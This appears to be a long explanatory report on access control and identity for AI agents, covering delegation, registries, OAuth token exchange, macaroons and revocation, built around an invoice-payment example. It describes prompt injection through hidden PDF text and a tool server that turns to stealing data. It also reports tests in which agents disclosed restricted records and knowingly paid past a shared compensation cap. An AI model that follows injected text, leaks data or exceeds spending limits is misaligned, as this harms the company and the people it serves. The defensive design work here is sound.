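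The formula works less well for a £9,000 invoice. The payments agent may release that amount alone, but the employee may not release anything, so the formula sends the invoice to the finance manager, which defeats the purpose of the £10,000 rule. If the company wants such payments to go out without a person's approval, it can give employees a narrow permission to have the payments agent release up to £10,000 for an order they placed, and only if the records match. They still could not release a payment by hand. Hardy's statistics file raises the same problem, because customers had no right to write to STAT, but Tymshare wanted the compiler to write to that file whenever a customer ran the compiler.

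When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's authority has to be calculated from the authority that remains. *Bounded Agents* (2026) takes the intersection of the previous agent's scope and the next agent's role at every step, and has the surrounding infrastructure calculate it so that no agent sets its own limits. Because an intersection can't be larger than the sets that form it, authority can shrink with each delegation but never grow, a rule called attenuation.

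The hardest set to determine is T, since a model that reads the PDF cannot safely decide what the PDF entitles it to do. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a trusted component outside the model. The prototype uses a template for each kind of workflow, and the paper suggests that a real deployment should also use company policy and confirmation from the user. In testing, none of 45 attacks succeeded with a minimal grant, but 30 succeeded when one external destination was added for convenience. Leaving out an operation that the tasks needed blocked all 45 legitimate actions.

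### An agent with no requester

Suppose the company now sets the payments agent to start whenever an invoice arrives by email. No employee has asked for anything, so it is unclear what R should contain.

If the designer drops R, the formula becomes E = A ∩ T, and the supplier's email largely determines T. This restores ambient authority and lets an outsider choose the request. If the designer treats the supplier as the requester, R is empty because suppliers have no permissions inside the company. E is then also empty, and the agent cannot pay anybody.

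Someone with the relevant authority can solve this by acting as the requester in advance. The finance manager could write a standing grant that lets the agent prepare, but not release, payments of up to £2,000 for invoices that match a completed order. This grant takes the place of R. For a matching £1,200 invoice, E contains only the action of preparing that payment. For the £12,400 cleaning invoice, E is empty, so the agent must stop and ask. The finance manager cannot grant more authority than they have, and a named person remains responsible for what the agent does overnight. *Bounded Agents* and *DelegateGuard* also begin every chain of authority with a human.

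### What happens when the requester's permissions get lost

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when R disappears during a handover. They ran each of their simulated company workflows with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro but no Claude or Gemini models. The simulations contained no prompt injection.

In the delegated-access test, an employee asks an assistant agent an ordinary planning question. The assistant can see only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent in HR, finance or security and passes on the reply. The specialist can open the full record, including fields the employee may not see. In one run, an employee called Alex asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Alex had permission to see six fields, such as the project's owner and cost centre. The finance specialist also returned four others, and Alex learned that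 a vendor's sealed bid was $2,437,910.

Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, and each of the ten models disclosed some in at least one of its nine runs. A language model judged the answers and counted paraphrases as disclosures. A search for exact markers that the researchers had planted in the restricted fields found only 32 cases, which suggests that a filter for exact text would miss many such leaks.

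Ma and colleagues deliberately made this configuration vulnerable. The employee's permissions were not passed on with the question, the specialist's tool did not filter any fields, and the specialist was instructed to trust the assistant and give complete answers. The restricted fields were also relevant to the question. The 78% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents leak in real companies, but it shows how little protection the models provided by themselves.

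The specialists had a tool for sending questions to the other agent, but none used it to ask about the employee's permissions. They called it eight times across six runs, always with a business question, such as which fiscal year applied, and always after opening the record. The omission is partly excusable because the tool's description said only that it sent a question to the other agent and didn't mention permissions.

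The models acting as HR specialists never disclosed pay in 30 runs, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21 of them. The employee had no right to either. A plausible explanation is that the models were judging which facts seemed private instead of applying the company's rules.

The fix restored R by having trusted code attach the employee's identity, the record in question and the list of permitted fields to every handover, and reject any handover without them before the specialist could run. In a retest, restricted information reached the employee in 0 of 20 runs, though with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends to about 16%. The retest also used only GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the ten models in the original 90 runs, so the two rates are not a clean before-and-after comparison.

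The repaired system may also have been less helpful than the results suggest. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as a response to the task if it contained at least one relevant keyword, and all 20 passed. In the one run they describe in detail, the assistant failed three times to fill in the handover correctly, so the specialist never ran and the assistant answered from the public directory instead. This failure was safe, but an employee might have found the answer rather thin. When the specialist does run, it still receives the full record, with only an instruction to leave fields out. Under the untrusted-model assumption, the database should remove those fields before the record reaches the model.

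### Misuse that stays within the granted authority

An agent can stay within E and still do something the company would object to. For example, the employee and the cleaning firm might agree to inflate the price. The order is still genuine, the cleaners did the work and the employee is allowed to ask for payment, so the payments agent has the authority to pay the inflated price.

One proposed defence is to check the purpose of each action. In *DelegateGuard*, every action has a stated purpose, and software outside the model allows the action only if that purpose falls within the one in the grant. Formatting a contract summary, for example, falls within the purpose of summarising the contract. A hijacked model can state an acceptable purpose for an unacceptable action. Tran-Truong and colleagues found that this gained the attacker nothing in their tests, but this was because separate limits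 on data and destinations still applied.

A purpose check is more useful if it compares the action with evidence. The payments system could require every payment to cite an unpaid invoice, and check the supplier, amount and account against the order. This would catch a second payment for the same cleaning job, but not the inflated price, which somebody who knows what cleaning costs would have to question.

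Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that one class of permission checks must let some leaks through. These checks look at a message's sender, stated purpose, operation, destination and declared data labels, but not at its content or length. If such a check permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also permit a message that contains a secret but matches the harmless one in all of those respects. For example, if the assistant agent may email the cleaning firm to say that payment is on its way, the check cannot stop it from adding the redundancy plan to the same email.

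In their experiments, this gap appeared where the proof predicts it. Across five simulated office workflows, *DelegateGuard* reduced the share of attacked runs that leaked from 73% to 20% without stopping any legitimate work. All the remaining leaks were in a code-review workflow, where the agent had to post comments that outsiders could read. A monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but the agents completed only 20% of their legitimate tasks, because many of those tasks involved sending confidential material to someone entitled to it. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore suggest using permission checks everywhere and adding content checks at destinations that outsiders can see.

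Most of the tests with real models used small open ones, which followed nearly all the injected instructions. The limits on data and destinations do not depend on the model, so the results for those limits should carry over to stronger models. But a stronger model might be much better at disguising a secret from a content check.

### Limits that only a total can breach

Narrowing each agent's authority also fails to protect a limit that several agents share. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, allowing each to buy one. Neither has more authority than the agent that delegated to it, so attenuation holds at every step, but the company ends up with two items. A single agent can also exceed a limit through a series of purchases that are each allowed. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the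 example of three $90 purchases that are each within a $100 limit but together exceed a daily limit of $250.

The compensation test in *EAIR* shows models doing this. One simulated customer contacts five service agents in turn over twelve simulated days, asking each for compensation without mentioning what the others have paid. Each agent may pay up to $20 without approval. The company's cap is $40 per customer per quarter, but it appears only in a handbook that agents have to search for, and no software enforces it. The agents also have reasons to pay without checking, because compensation raises the customer's satisfaction score and looking up earlier payments uses most of the time allowed for a ticket.

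In 47 of 60 runs, payments that were each permitted together exceeded the cap. This was common even without stronger pressure to meet performance targets, which raised the number from 21 of 30 runs to 26 of 30. Agents' ignorance of earlier payments explains only part of the result. Across the 48 runs that exceeded the cap in any way, the agent that crossed it could see the previous total in about 69% of cases. Only one agent explicitly acknowledged the cap. In one run, the billing agent read that earlier payments totalled $40 and paid another $10. The next agent read $50 and paid $15.

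The usual way to enforce a shared spending limit is to keep a counter outside the models that deducts money before any agent spends it. Suppose the company allows £20,000 of automatic payments a day and has already made £14,000 of them. Two agents check the total at the same moment, see £6,000 left and pay £5,000 each, which brings the day's payments to £24,000. To prevent this, the counter must check and reserve the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first agent's reservation then leaves £1,000, so the counter refuses the second agent's request. If a payment definitely fails, the counter releases the money reserved for it.

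*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that with this kind of reservation, spending on a task never exceeds the task's budget, however many sub-agents take part and whatever the timing. It also gives each payment an identifier that stays the same when an agent retries, so a lost reply does not lead to a second payment. But the proof covers each task separately, so an attacker who splits a goal into twelve tasks with budgets of £10,000 each can spend £120,000. Preventing this requires another budget for the person or agent behind all the tasks.

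The company also has to choose what to count. A £20,000 daily cap would not catch the employee in the earlier example, who splits the £12,400 cleaning bill into two of £6,200. A running total for each order would reach £12,400 and send the second payment to a person. If the employee split the order as well, only a running total for each supplier would work, and it would fail if the supplier had two names. *Compositional Policy Violations* makes the general point that a running total works only if the software correctly links each event to the person, customer or other entity the limit applies to.

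Shared counters matter most when many agents react to the same event. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty procurement agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, in a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. On most days they buy independently and stay well below that limit, but if a price alert prompts them all to buy at once, their orders could total $2.5 million. The proposed system charges every order to one ledger and rejects any order that would exceed the limit. This makes all fifty agents depend on the ledger, and a hijacked agent could use up the day's allowance and stop the others from buying. A smaller limit for each agent, in addition to the shared one, would reduce that risk.

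To fix the problem in their compensation test, Ma and colleagues added a shared total that checked every payment against what the customer had already received that quarter. The cap held in all 20 retest runs. But their audit of those runs found that after the finance agent had rejected a request for compensation, a different service agent sometimes paid it under its own $20 allowance. The total stayed below $40, so the check did not block the payment. To prevent this, the system would have to record the refusal against the customer's request, so that it still applies when the customer asks another agent.

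## Agent identity: telling which agent acted, and for whom

To calculate an agent's effective authority, the payments system has to know which agent is making a request and who asked for it. People tend to call all of this "identity", but an organisation needs answers to four separate questions:

- Which running program sent this request?
- Who owns the program, in the sense of answering for what it does and being able to switch it off?
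- For whom is it acting at the moment?
- Does it deserve trust with this task?

Verifying the answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. In the invoice example, the payments system can check a key and be confident that the request came from the real payments agent. But the person who set up that agent may have left the company. The head of finance systems may now own it and have never heard of the cleaning invoice, because the agent is acting for the employee who ordered the cleaning. Even if that employee did ask for the payment, hidden text in the PDF may have changed the account number.

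The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) divides identity further. It comes from a threat-modelling group at the foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards. The group counts at least five identities in an agent system: the software, the particular running copy of it, the context that shapes its behaviour, the credential holder, and the subject it acts for. The first three all concern which program is running, and the list omits the owner.

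None of the five establishes that an agent or tool is trustworthy, either. The group describes demonstrations in which researchers built a tool server with a harmless name, such as one offering a random fact of the day. The server worked normally at first and later began stealing data. Checking its identity before and after the change would have given the same correct answer.

### Impersonation and delegation in the log

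Impersonation means that an agent acts with a person's own credentials, so other systems see only the person. Under delegation, the agent uses its own credentials, so those systems can see both. Call the employee in the invoice example Maria Lopez. The same request would leave one of these two entries in the payments system's log:

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07 | 10:42:07 |
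| Who acted | Maria Lopez | Payments agent, copy 3 |
| Acting for | (blank) | Maria Lopez |
| Request came through | (blank) | Assistant agent, copy 11 |
| Permission used | Maria Lopez's account | Grant 2041: settle invoice 881 |
| Action | Prepare payment of £12,400 | Prepare payment of £12,400 |
| Result | Waiting for finance manager | Waiting for finance manager |

Suppose the money goes to the wrong account. An investigator cannot tell from the impersonation entry whether Maria typed the wrong number, her agent followed hidden text, or a thief used her password. Maria therefore can't prove her innocence, and she can blame the agent even if she was at fault. The company has lost non-repudiation, the security term for evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it.

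The delegation entry would point the investigator to two agents and the job they were doing, but would not explain why the account was wrong. The entry is only as reliable as the source of its "acting for" field. If the payments agent's model fills in that field, a hijacked model can enter the finance manager's name. The name should come from the system that logged Maria in, inside a signed grant that agents can pass on but not alter. The OpenID Foundation group would also log who issued the grant, when it was valid, how its scope narrowed as it was passed on, and whether the final system allowed the action.

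Impersonation weakens ordinary security controls too. Rate limits and software that looks for unusual activity depend on each credential belonging to one actor with fairly steady habits. If Maria opens forty files a day and her agent opens four thousand, the company will either get constant alarms or raise the threshold, which would let a thief with her password open thousands of files unnoticed. A misbehaving agent is also harder to stop, because revoking the credential locks Maria out as well.

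### Shared credentials and four-month tokens

The OpenID Foundation group considers credential sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its members describe private equity firms whose AI assistants use partners' credentials to log in to email and document stores and investigate companies the firms may buy, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases the logs record the agent's work as the person's.

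Members also saw production systems that stored tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use. A token is data that a system accepts as proof of permission, and it normally expires quickly so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless. The group recommends a lifetime of minutes for most agent work.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes the same habits. People give agents their personal and work passwords. Developers give them long-lived API keys, which are fixed strings that identify a customer to an online service and work for anyone who has a copy. Developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Many also run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so the agent is in effect impersonating them, even if nobody has given it a password.

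An agent can also ask for credentials partway through a job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a way to request more information from the user. NIST warns that agents could use this feature to collect passwords and impersonate the user, and the MCP specification advises against requesting sensitive information this way.

The two documents are good evidence that these habits exist, including in firms that handle very sensitive information, but neither measures how common they are. The OpenID Foundation group names no firms and gives no counts, and it has an interest in the standards it recommends. NIST drew on public comments and conversations with the industry, so the two accounts may partly reflect the same people's experience.

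Teams reuse existing keys because that is the quickest way to connect an agent to company systems, and identity teams told the OpenID Foundation group that they get days, not months, to do it. Model developers also contribute to the problem, because direct access to most language models over the internet, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required an API key in March 2026.

### How a running program proves what it is

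A company can avoid storing a long-lived secret for each agent by having its infrastructure check the running program and then issue a short-lived credential. Infrastructure engineers call a running program a workload, so this is workload identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for it, and SPIRE is software that implements the framework. Booth and colleagues name the pair as one possible way to identify agents. For the payments agent, the process would go roughly as follows:

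1. An administrator registers the name "payments agent" and describes the program entitled to it, for example by the account it runs under and the exact software package it was started from.
2. A small helper program runs on each of the company's machines. It proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider. SPIRE calls this helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.
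3. The payments agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't present a password or key.
4. The helper asks the operating system which program is making the request, and compares that program's properties with the registered description. This check is called attestation.
5. If they match, the helper gives the payments agent a private key and a certificate signed by the central server. The certificate contains the agent's name and expires after an hour by default.
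6. The payments agent shows the certificate to the payments system and proves that it holds the matching private key. The payments system checks the central server's signature.
7. Well before the hour is up, the helper supplies a new key and certificate. This is rotation, and it continues for as long as the program runs and its registration remains valid.

The short lifetime greatly reduces how long a thief can use a stolen credential. Someone who copies a four-month token at a random moment can use it for two months on average, unless somebody revokes it, while someone who copies the certificate and its key has at most an hour. However, an attacker who controls the payments agent's program on the company's machine can keep obtaining new certificates, and an attacker who uses prompt injection does not need one.

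Attestation is also only as precise as the registered description. If the administrator registers only a user account, any program running under that account can get the agent's name. On an employee's laptop, the agent and the employee often share an account, so the helper has little to distinguish them by. All copies of the program that match the description get the same name, so the log needs a separate identifier for each copy.

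S2i2's commentary *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own* says that guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommends that agents be able to prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. For most agents, that code is the harness. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, where the company's helper cannot inspect it. Checking the harness's code also does not cover the text that the model reads.

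### The agent registry

Attestation requires a list of approved programs, which a company can turn into an agent registry by adding who owns each agent. ABT Labs, a research site, proposes that each entry contain a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, the agent's level of autonomy, its risk tier, the systems it may use and actions it may take, its permitted MCP servers, and its status (active, suspended or decommissioned).

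The entry should also state a purpose. For the payments agent, this might be "prepare payments for invoices that match a completed order, and release those of up to £10,000". A reviewer can then see that the agent does not need permission to edit supplier records. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that lacks these safeguards. A team in a hurry gives it an existing service account (a login made for software) with broad purchasing permissions and no named sponsor, so nobody is responsible for watching it. Without impersonating anyone, the agent places orders outside company policy and changes suppliers' bank details during a routine data "fix". Auditors notice two weeks later and have to reconstruct events from chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

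A registry can limit what agents do only if other systems refuse unregistered agents. In ABT Labs' scheme, an agent with no entry gets no credentials. With SPIFFE, the central server would issue certificates only for active entries, and the payments system would accept only those certificates. An agent that logs in as Maria gets around these controls because it never requests a certificate. The registry is likely to miss agents that impersonate people unless the company also forbids and looks for shared credentials. Agents on employees' own computers are also hard to manage from a central list, according to NIST.

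Large organisations may not have a single registry. In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

To retire an agent, the company has to change its status, stop its triggers, stop renewing its certificates, and cancel its refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without anyone logging in again. The OpenID Foundation group warns that an agent may still hold these tokens after finishing its task. The company must then remove the agent's permissions from every system that has a record of it. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, could help. Never reusing the agent's name is safest, because a new "payments agent" could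 inherit any permission that somebody forgot to delete from the old one.

### Four hard cases

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of every task. The records agent and the payments agent may run the same model under different system prompts, but their keys and tools distinguish them. A harder case arises if somebody changes the records agent's prompt from "answer only questions about the requester's own orders" to "be as helpful as possible". The program, certificate and permissions stay the same, but the agent may behave very differently.

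The OpenID Foundation group finds that existing identity frameworks cannot represent this difference, and argues that an agent's identity should include its behavioural configuration. A company could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved prompt, tool list and settings in the registry, and refuse to start the agent if its current configuration doesn't match. This would catch unapproved edits, but not a false entry in the agent's memory or hidden text in a PDF it reads. If two approved prompts serve different purposes or need different permissions, the company should treat them as two agents with separate names.

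The group lists as an open question whether an agent should keep its identity after an update. Keeping the name preserves a continuous history and avoids recreating permissions in each system, but people may trust the new model because of the old one's record. One solution is to keep the name but tie test results to a specific model version. After a change of model, the payments agent could still prepare payments but not release them without approval until it passed the company's tests again.

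This works only if the company knows that the model has changed. Some developers offer model names that always point to their newest version, and safeguards like Anthropic's may pass a request to an older one. The log should include the model version that answered each call, if the developer supplies it.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that company identity systems assume human users, whereas an agent may run for minutes and pass work to sub-agents. Suppose the records agent creates a sub-agent for five seconds to read one completion certificate. Nobody could review a registry entry for it in that time, so the company could register the type of sub-agent once, with an owner and a maximum set of permissions. Each copy would automatically get its own identifier, a link to the agent that created it, and a credential that expires with the task instead of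 after the default one hour.

Many sub-agents are only separate prompts inside the program that created them. The operating system runs a single program, so attestation can't distinguish the agents within it, and the harness has to label their actions in the log. Those labels may be enough if a sub-agent has the same permissions as its creator. If it needs narrower permissions, it should run as a separate program with its own credential.

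Booth and colleagues ask whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. An agent probably needs both a lasting name that links it to its owner and history, and a temporary identifier for each copy and task.

After an agent's owner leaves, automatic rotation can keep supplying the agent with fresh credentials for years. The certificates are short-lived, but the registration used to issue them may have no end date. If the agent was using the owner's own login, closing that account will break the agent, so a colleague may be tempted to keep the account open.

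The company can connect the registry to its staff records, so that when an agent's owner leaves, somebody else has a deadline to take over and review the agent's permissions. If nobody does, the system suspends the agent. Immediate suspension might be right for an agent with a risky job, but it could stop supplier payments on the day a manager resigns, so important agents need a deputy owner. The company must also check separately for any standing grants the departing owner made. If a finance manager had authorised the agent to prepare small payments overnight, appointing a new owner would not renew that authority.

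### Do existing identity standards suffice?

NIST argues that today's identity standards and good practice are the foundation for agent identity, although they will have to evolve. Besides SPIFFE, it relies mainly on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give an application a limited token instead of a password. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* identifies shortcomings in OAuth 2.1 and in two login standards, SAML and OpenID Connect, and proposes new, richer agent identities that other systems can verify.

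Some of the disagreement is about permissions. 1Password, which sells credential-management software, argues that fixed policies suit ordinary programs but can go out of date as an agent interprets its task and chooses its next action. A reader commenting on NIST's post similarly objects that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Both are right, but a better identity standard would not fix either problem, because the payments agent could be identified perfectly and still pay an inflated invoice.

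Another objection concerns agents that work across organisations. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the administrators, machines and key management behind it. Anyone who accepts an agent from another company depends on all of these, and the dependencies accumulate when several companies' agents work together. The OpenID Foundation group also sees a gap and proposes its own OpenID Federation standard as one way to fill it. This matters much less for the three agents in the invoice example, because one company runs all of them and already depends on its own administrators.

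The group finds that, even inside one company, current standards work when a person authorises an application but work poorly when the person authorises an agent that creates a sub-agent that calls a tool. OAuth is also designed for one person granting access, whereas an assistant in a chat channel may serve twelve people with different permissions. Using only the permissions of the person who asks would be unsafe, since all twelve can read the reply. The safe choice is to show only what every member may see, but standard OAuth cannot express that rule, so the company has to build it.

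Despite these gaps, companies could already have used existing standards to give those agents their own identities and shorter-lived tokens, instead of shared passwords and four-month tokens. A new standard would not help a team that has three days to connect an agent and uses whichever key is easiest to get. A company can start with the existing standards for naming its agents, and add its own records of prompts, model versions and sub-agents where the standards don't cover them.

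NIST has not yet produced a tested design for companies to copy. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October as the second post in a series that began in August. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, reported more than 600 formal responses to the February concept paper and still described the demonstration project as planned.

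By mid-November, the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (the NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of those comments and an online resource hub. The page uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The centre was still accepting comments on a rolling basis and had not yet published a draft project description.

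## Carrying limits along a delegation chain: tokens, revocation and enforcement

Even if the payments system verifies that a request came from the real payments agent, acting for Maria Lopez, it can't determine from that what Maria allowed. She told the assistant agent to settle one invoice. Her request then passed through two agents, and either model could have changed it. The request therefore has to carry the limits she set, in a form the agents cannot loosen.

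### One grant, three tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the most widely applicable standard for carrying limits along a delegation chain. It lets a program trade one token for another at an authorisation server, the service that issues a company's tokens. The program sends a subject token, which represents the person it wants to act for, and can also send an actor token, which represents whoever will do the acting. If the server approves the request, the new token can name both. A program that sends only a subject token can get impersonation but not delegation, because the server has no actor to name.

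For the cleaning invoice, the exchanges could go like this:

1. Maria logs in, and the server issues a token that represents her. A field called "may act" names the assistant agent as a program that may act for her.
2. She tells the assistant agent to settle the invoice. Its harness sends the server her token as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and asks for a token to use with the payments agent.
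3. The server checks the company's policy, records the permission as grant 2041 and issues the second token.
4. The assistant agent sends its payment request, with that token attached.
5. The payments agent trades the second token, together with its own actor token, for a third one that the payments system will accept.
6. The payments agent presents the third token. The payments system prepares the payment and waits for the finance manager.

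| Field | Maria's token | Assistant agent's token | Payments agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for | Maria Lopez | Maria Lopez | Maria Lopez |
| Current actor | (none) | Assistant agent, copy 11 | Payments agent, copy 3 |
| Earlier actors | (none) | (none) | Assistant agent, copy 11 |
| May act next | Assistant agent | Payments agent | (none) |
| Accepted by | Authorisation server | Payments agent | Payments system |
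| Permission | Whatever Maria may delegate | Request payment of invoice 881 | Prepare £12,400 for invoice 881, to the account on file |
| Expires | 18:00 | 10:47 | 10:47 |

This company's server narrows the permission at each step, which the standard doesn't require. Jones and colleagues leave the tokens' contents and security properties to whoever deploys them, so the server has to work out each agent's effective authority and put only that in the token.

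Programs can also accidentally request more access than they need. A request that lists several permissions and several services covers every permission at every service. If an agent requests "read" and "pay" for both the supplier database and the payments system, it is requesting four permissions but probably needs only two. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

The standard lets a company decide whether programs must identify themselves before exchanging a token. A company should require this, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

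### What the payments system may conclude from earlier agents

The third token lists the assistant agent as an earlier actor, but the standard forbids the payments system from using that fact to decide whether to allow a request. For instance, it may not refuse a payment because the request came through an agent that reads outside email. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only", and a receiver must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor.

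An investigator can still read the history afterwards, and the authorisation server can act on it sooner. When the payments agent exchanges the second token, the assistant agent is still that token's current actor, so the server can refuse the exchange if the registry lists the assistant agent as suspended. The server could also add a top-level field to the new token to record that the job involved outside email, which the payments system may then take into account.

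The history may also be wrong. The standard requires the server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that they belong to the same job. An agent that had kept Maria's token from an old job could present it with an actor token from a new one, and get back a token recording a handover that never happened. The "may act" field restricts which agents can try this, but it doesn't stop the agents it names.

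Several people have proposed fixes. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a delegation path, and define six ways to do both. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would give the actor field the same structure in several types of token. Both are individual drafts, so a company that needs a verified delegation history today has to build support for it into its own authorisation server.

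### Macaroons: limits that a holder can only tighten

Token exchange requires a call to the server at every step. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. The restrictions are called caveats, and each one goes into a chain of keyed hashes:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC takes a key and a message and produces a short value that nobody can compute without the key. K is a secret that only the issuing service knows, id is the macaroon's identifier, and cᵢ is the i-th caveat. Each step's result is the key for the next step. A macaroon contains the identifier, the list of caveats and only the last value in the chain, which acts as its signature.

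Suppose the payments system issues the assistant agent a macaroon with signature s₁ and one caveat, c₁, "prepare payments for Maria's own orders". Before passing it on, the assistant agent adds c₂, "invoice 881 only, up to £12,400". It computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and sends the payments agent the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁. When the payments system receives the macaroon with a request, it recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₂. Then it checks the request against both caveats.

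The payments agent can add a third caveat, using s₂ as the key. To remove c₂ it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. If it deletes c₂ from the list and still sends s₂, the payments system will compute s₁, find a mismatch with s₂ and refuse the request. Adding "up to £50,000" won't raise the limit, because all the caveats must hold and the £12,400 limit is still there.

So a holder can't remove a macaroon's caveats, but it doesn't have to add any. The assistant agent still has the version without c₂ and could send that on if it were hijacked. Its harness therefore has to add the caveat rather than leave the choice to the model. An authorisation server can refuse to issue a token that is too broad, which seems worth the extra call when money is involved.

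Another drawback of macaroons is that only the service that issued one can check it, because checking requires K, and anyone who has K can also forge macaroons. The records agent could not verify a macaroon issued by the payments system. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and outline a public-key version that avoids it.

The most useful feature of macaroons for agents may be the third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service. The payments system could attach the caveat "the finance manager has approved invoice 881" to any macaroon for more than £10,000. The company's approval service would issue a second, short-lived macaroon once the manager had approved, and the payments system would refuse the payment without it. The payments agent's model could not produce this second macaroon itself, so falsely writing that the manager had approved would not get the payment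 through.

### Making a stolen token useless

Macaroons and most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Tokens are easier to steal from agents than from ordinary programs because a careless developer may let a token into a prompt, and from there it can reach a log, a memory file or an email.

A sender-constrained token works only for the holder it was issued to. Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe one method in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The payments agent holds a private key, and the server ties the agent's token to the matching public key. The agent's harness uses the private key to sign a fresh proof for every request, and the payments system checks that the proof matches the token. A thief who has only the token can't sign the proof. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP on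 every authorised request, so the method is practical at scale.

Another method, mutual TLS, ties the token to the certificate the agent uses for its encrypted connections. This suits a company that already gives its agents short-lived certificates through SPIFFE.

Either way, the private key belongs in the harness, where the model can't read it. If hidden text in a PDF then tricks the model into emailing its token to a stranger, the stranger can't use it without the key. But an attacker who controls the model's output doesn't need to steal the token, because the harness will sign whatever requests the model makes.

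### How long a revoked grant keeps working

Suppose that at 10:43 Maria cancels grant 2041 because the cleaners have billed her for the wrong month. The payments agent's token has an expiry time of 10:47, but how long it actually works depends on how the cancellation reaches the payments system.

| The payments system | The cancelled grant can still work for |
|---|---|
| Waits for the token to expire | 4 minutes |
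| Downloads a list of cancelled grants every 30 seconds | About 30 seconds, plus the time to update and send the list |
| Asks the authorisation server before each payment | As long as it takes to finish a payment already under way |

The last option is the safest, but it makes every payment depend on the server being reachable. For payments, a company should probably refuse requests while the server is down. For something like reading a meeting room calendar, it could accept any token that hasn't expired.

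Revocation also has to reach the tokens further down the chain, but token exchange does not ensure that it does. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and they leave it to each deployment to pass on revocations. Cancelling the assistant agent's token would not, by itself, affect the token the payments agent received in exchange for it.

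Issuing new tokens can extend the delay before a cancellation takes effect. If the server gives each token a fresh lifetime L and never checks for cancellation, a chain of n tokens can keep a grant usable for up to nL after the server issued the first, or fifteen minutes for three five-minute tokens. A company can prevent this by requiring that no token expire later than the one it came from, and that every token carry the grant's number, so that cancelling grant 2041 cancels all its tokens.

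The service that issued a macaroon can easily cancel every copy at once, because all copies have the same identifier and the service can refuse that identifier. Cancelling only the payments agent's copy is harder, because the service never saw the assistant agent make it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest lifetimes as short as a few seconds, or a third-party caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service.

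None of this helps if the work has already passed the last check. At 10:43 the cleaning payment is waiting for the finance manager's approval. If she approves it at 11:00, every token will have expired, but the payments system may no longer require one because it accepted the request at 10:42. The system therefore has to check grant 2041 again just before it sends the money.

### Transaction tokens

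A transaction token carries the details of one job through a company's systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) specifies a signed token that lasts for minutes or less. A single service issues the tokens within each trust domain (a group of systems under common security policies). In one example, the token records an instruction to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and every later program receives the same details and can detect any change to them.

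This would work well for the cleaning invoice. The token could state the invoice number, the amount and the account on file. The payments system would read these details from the token and ignore any account number the payments agent's model had written. This protects Maria only if the details come from the supplier database. If the issuing service copies them from the PDF, it will sign the attacker's account number.

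The draft requires each program to pass the token on unchanged, so authority does not narrow at each step. The records agent would hold the same token as the payments agent and could present it to the payments system, so the payments system must check separately which agent is calling. The draft forbids programs from using these tokens as proof of who they are. A replacement token may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them.

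Tulshibagwale and colleagues also warn that transaction tokens do not resist replay. A system can store each transaction's identifier and reject repeats, but this is difficult when several copies of the system share no memory. The draft also allows a transaction token to expire later than the token the program exchanged for it, so a company that wants to forbid this has to set that rule itself.

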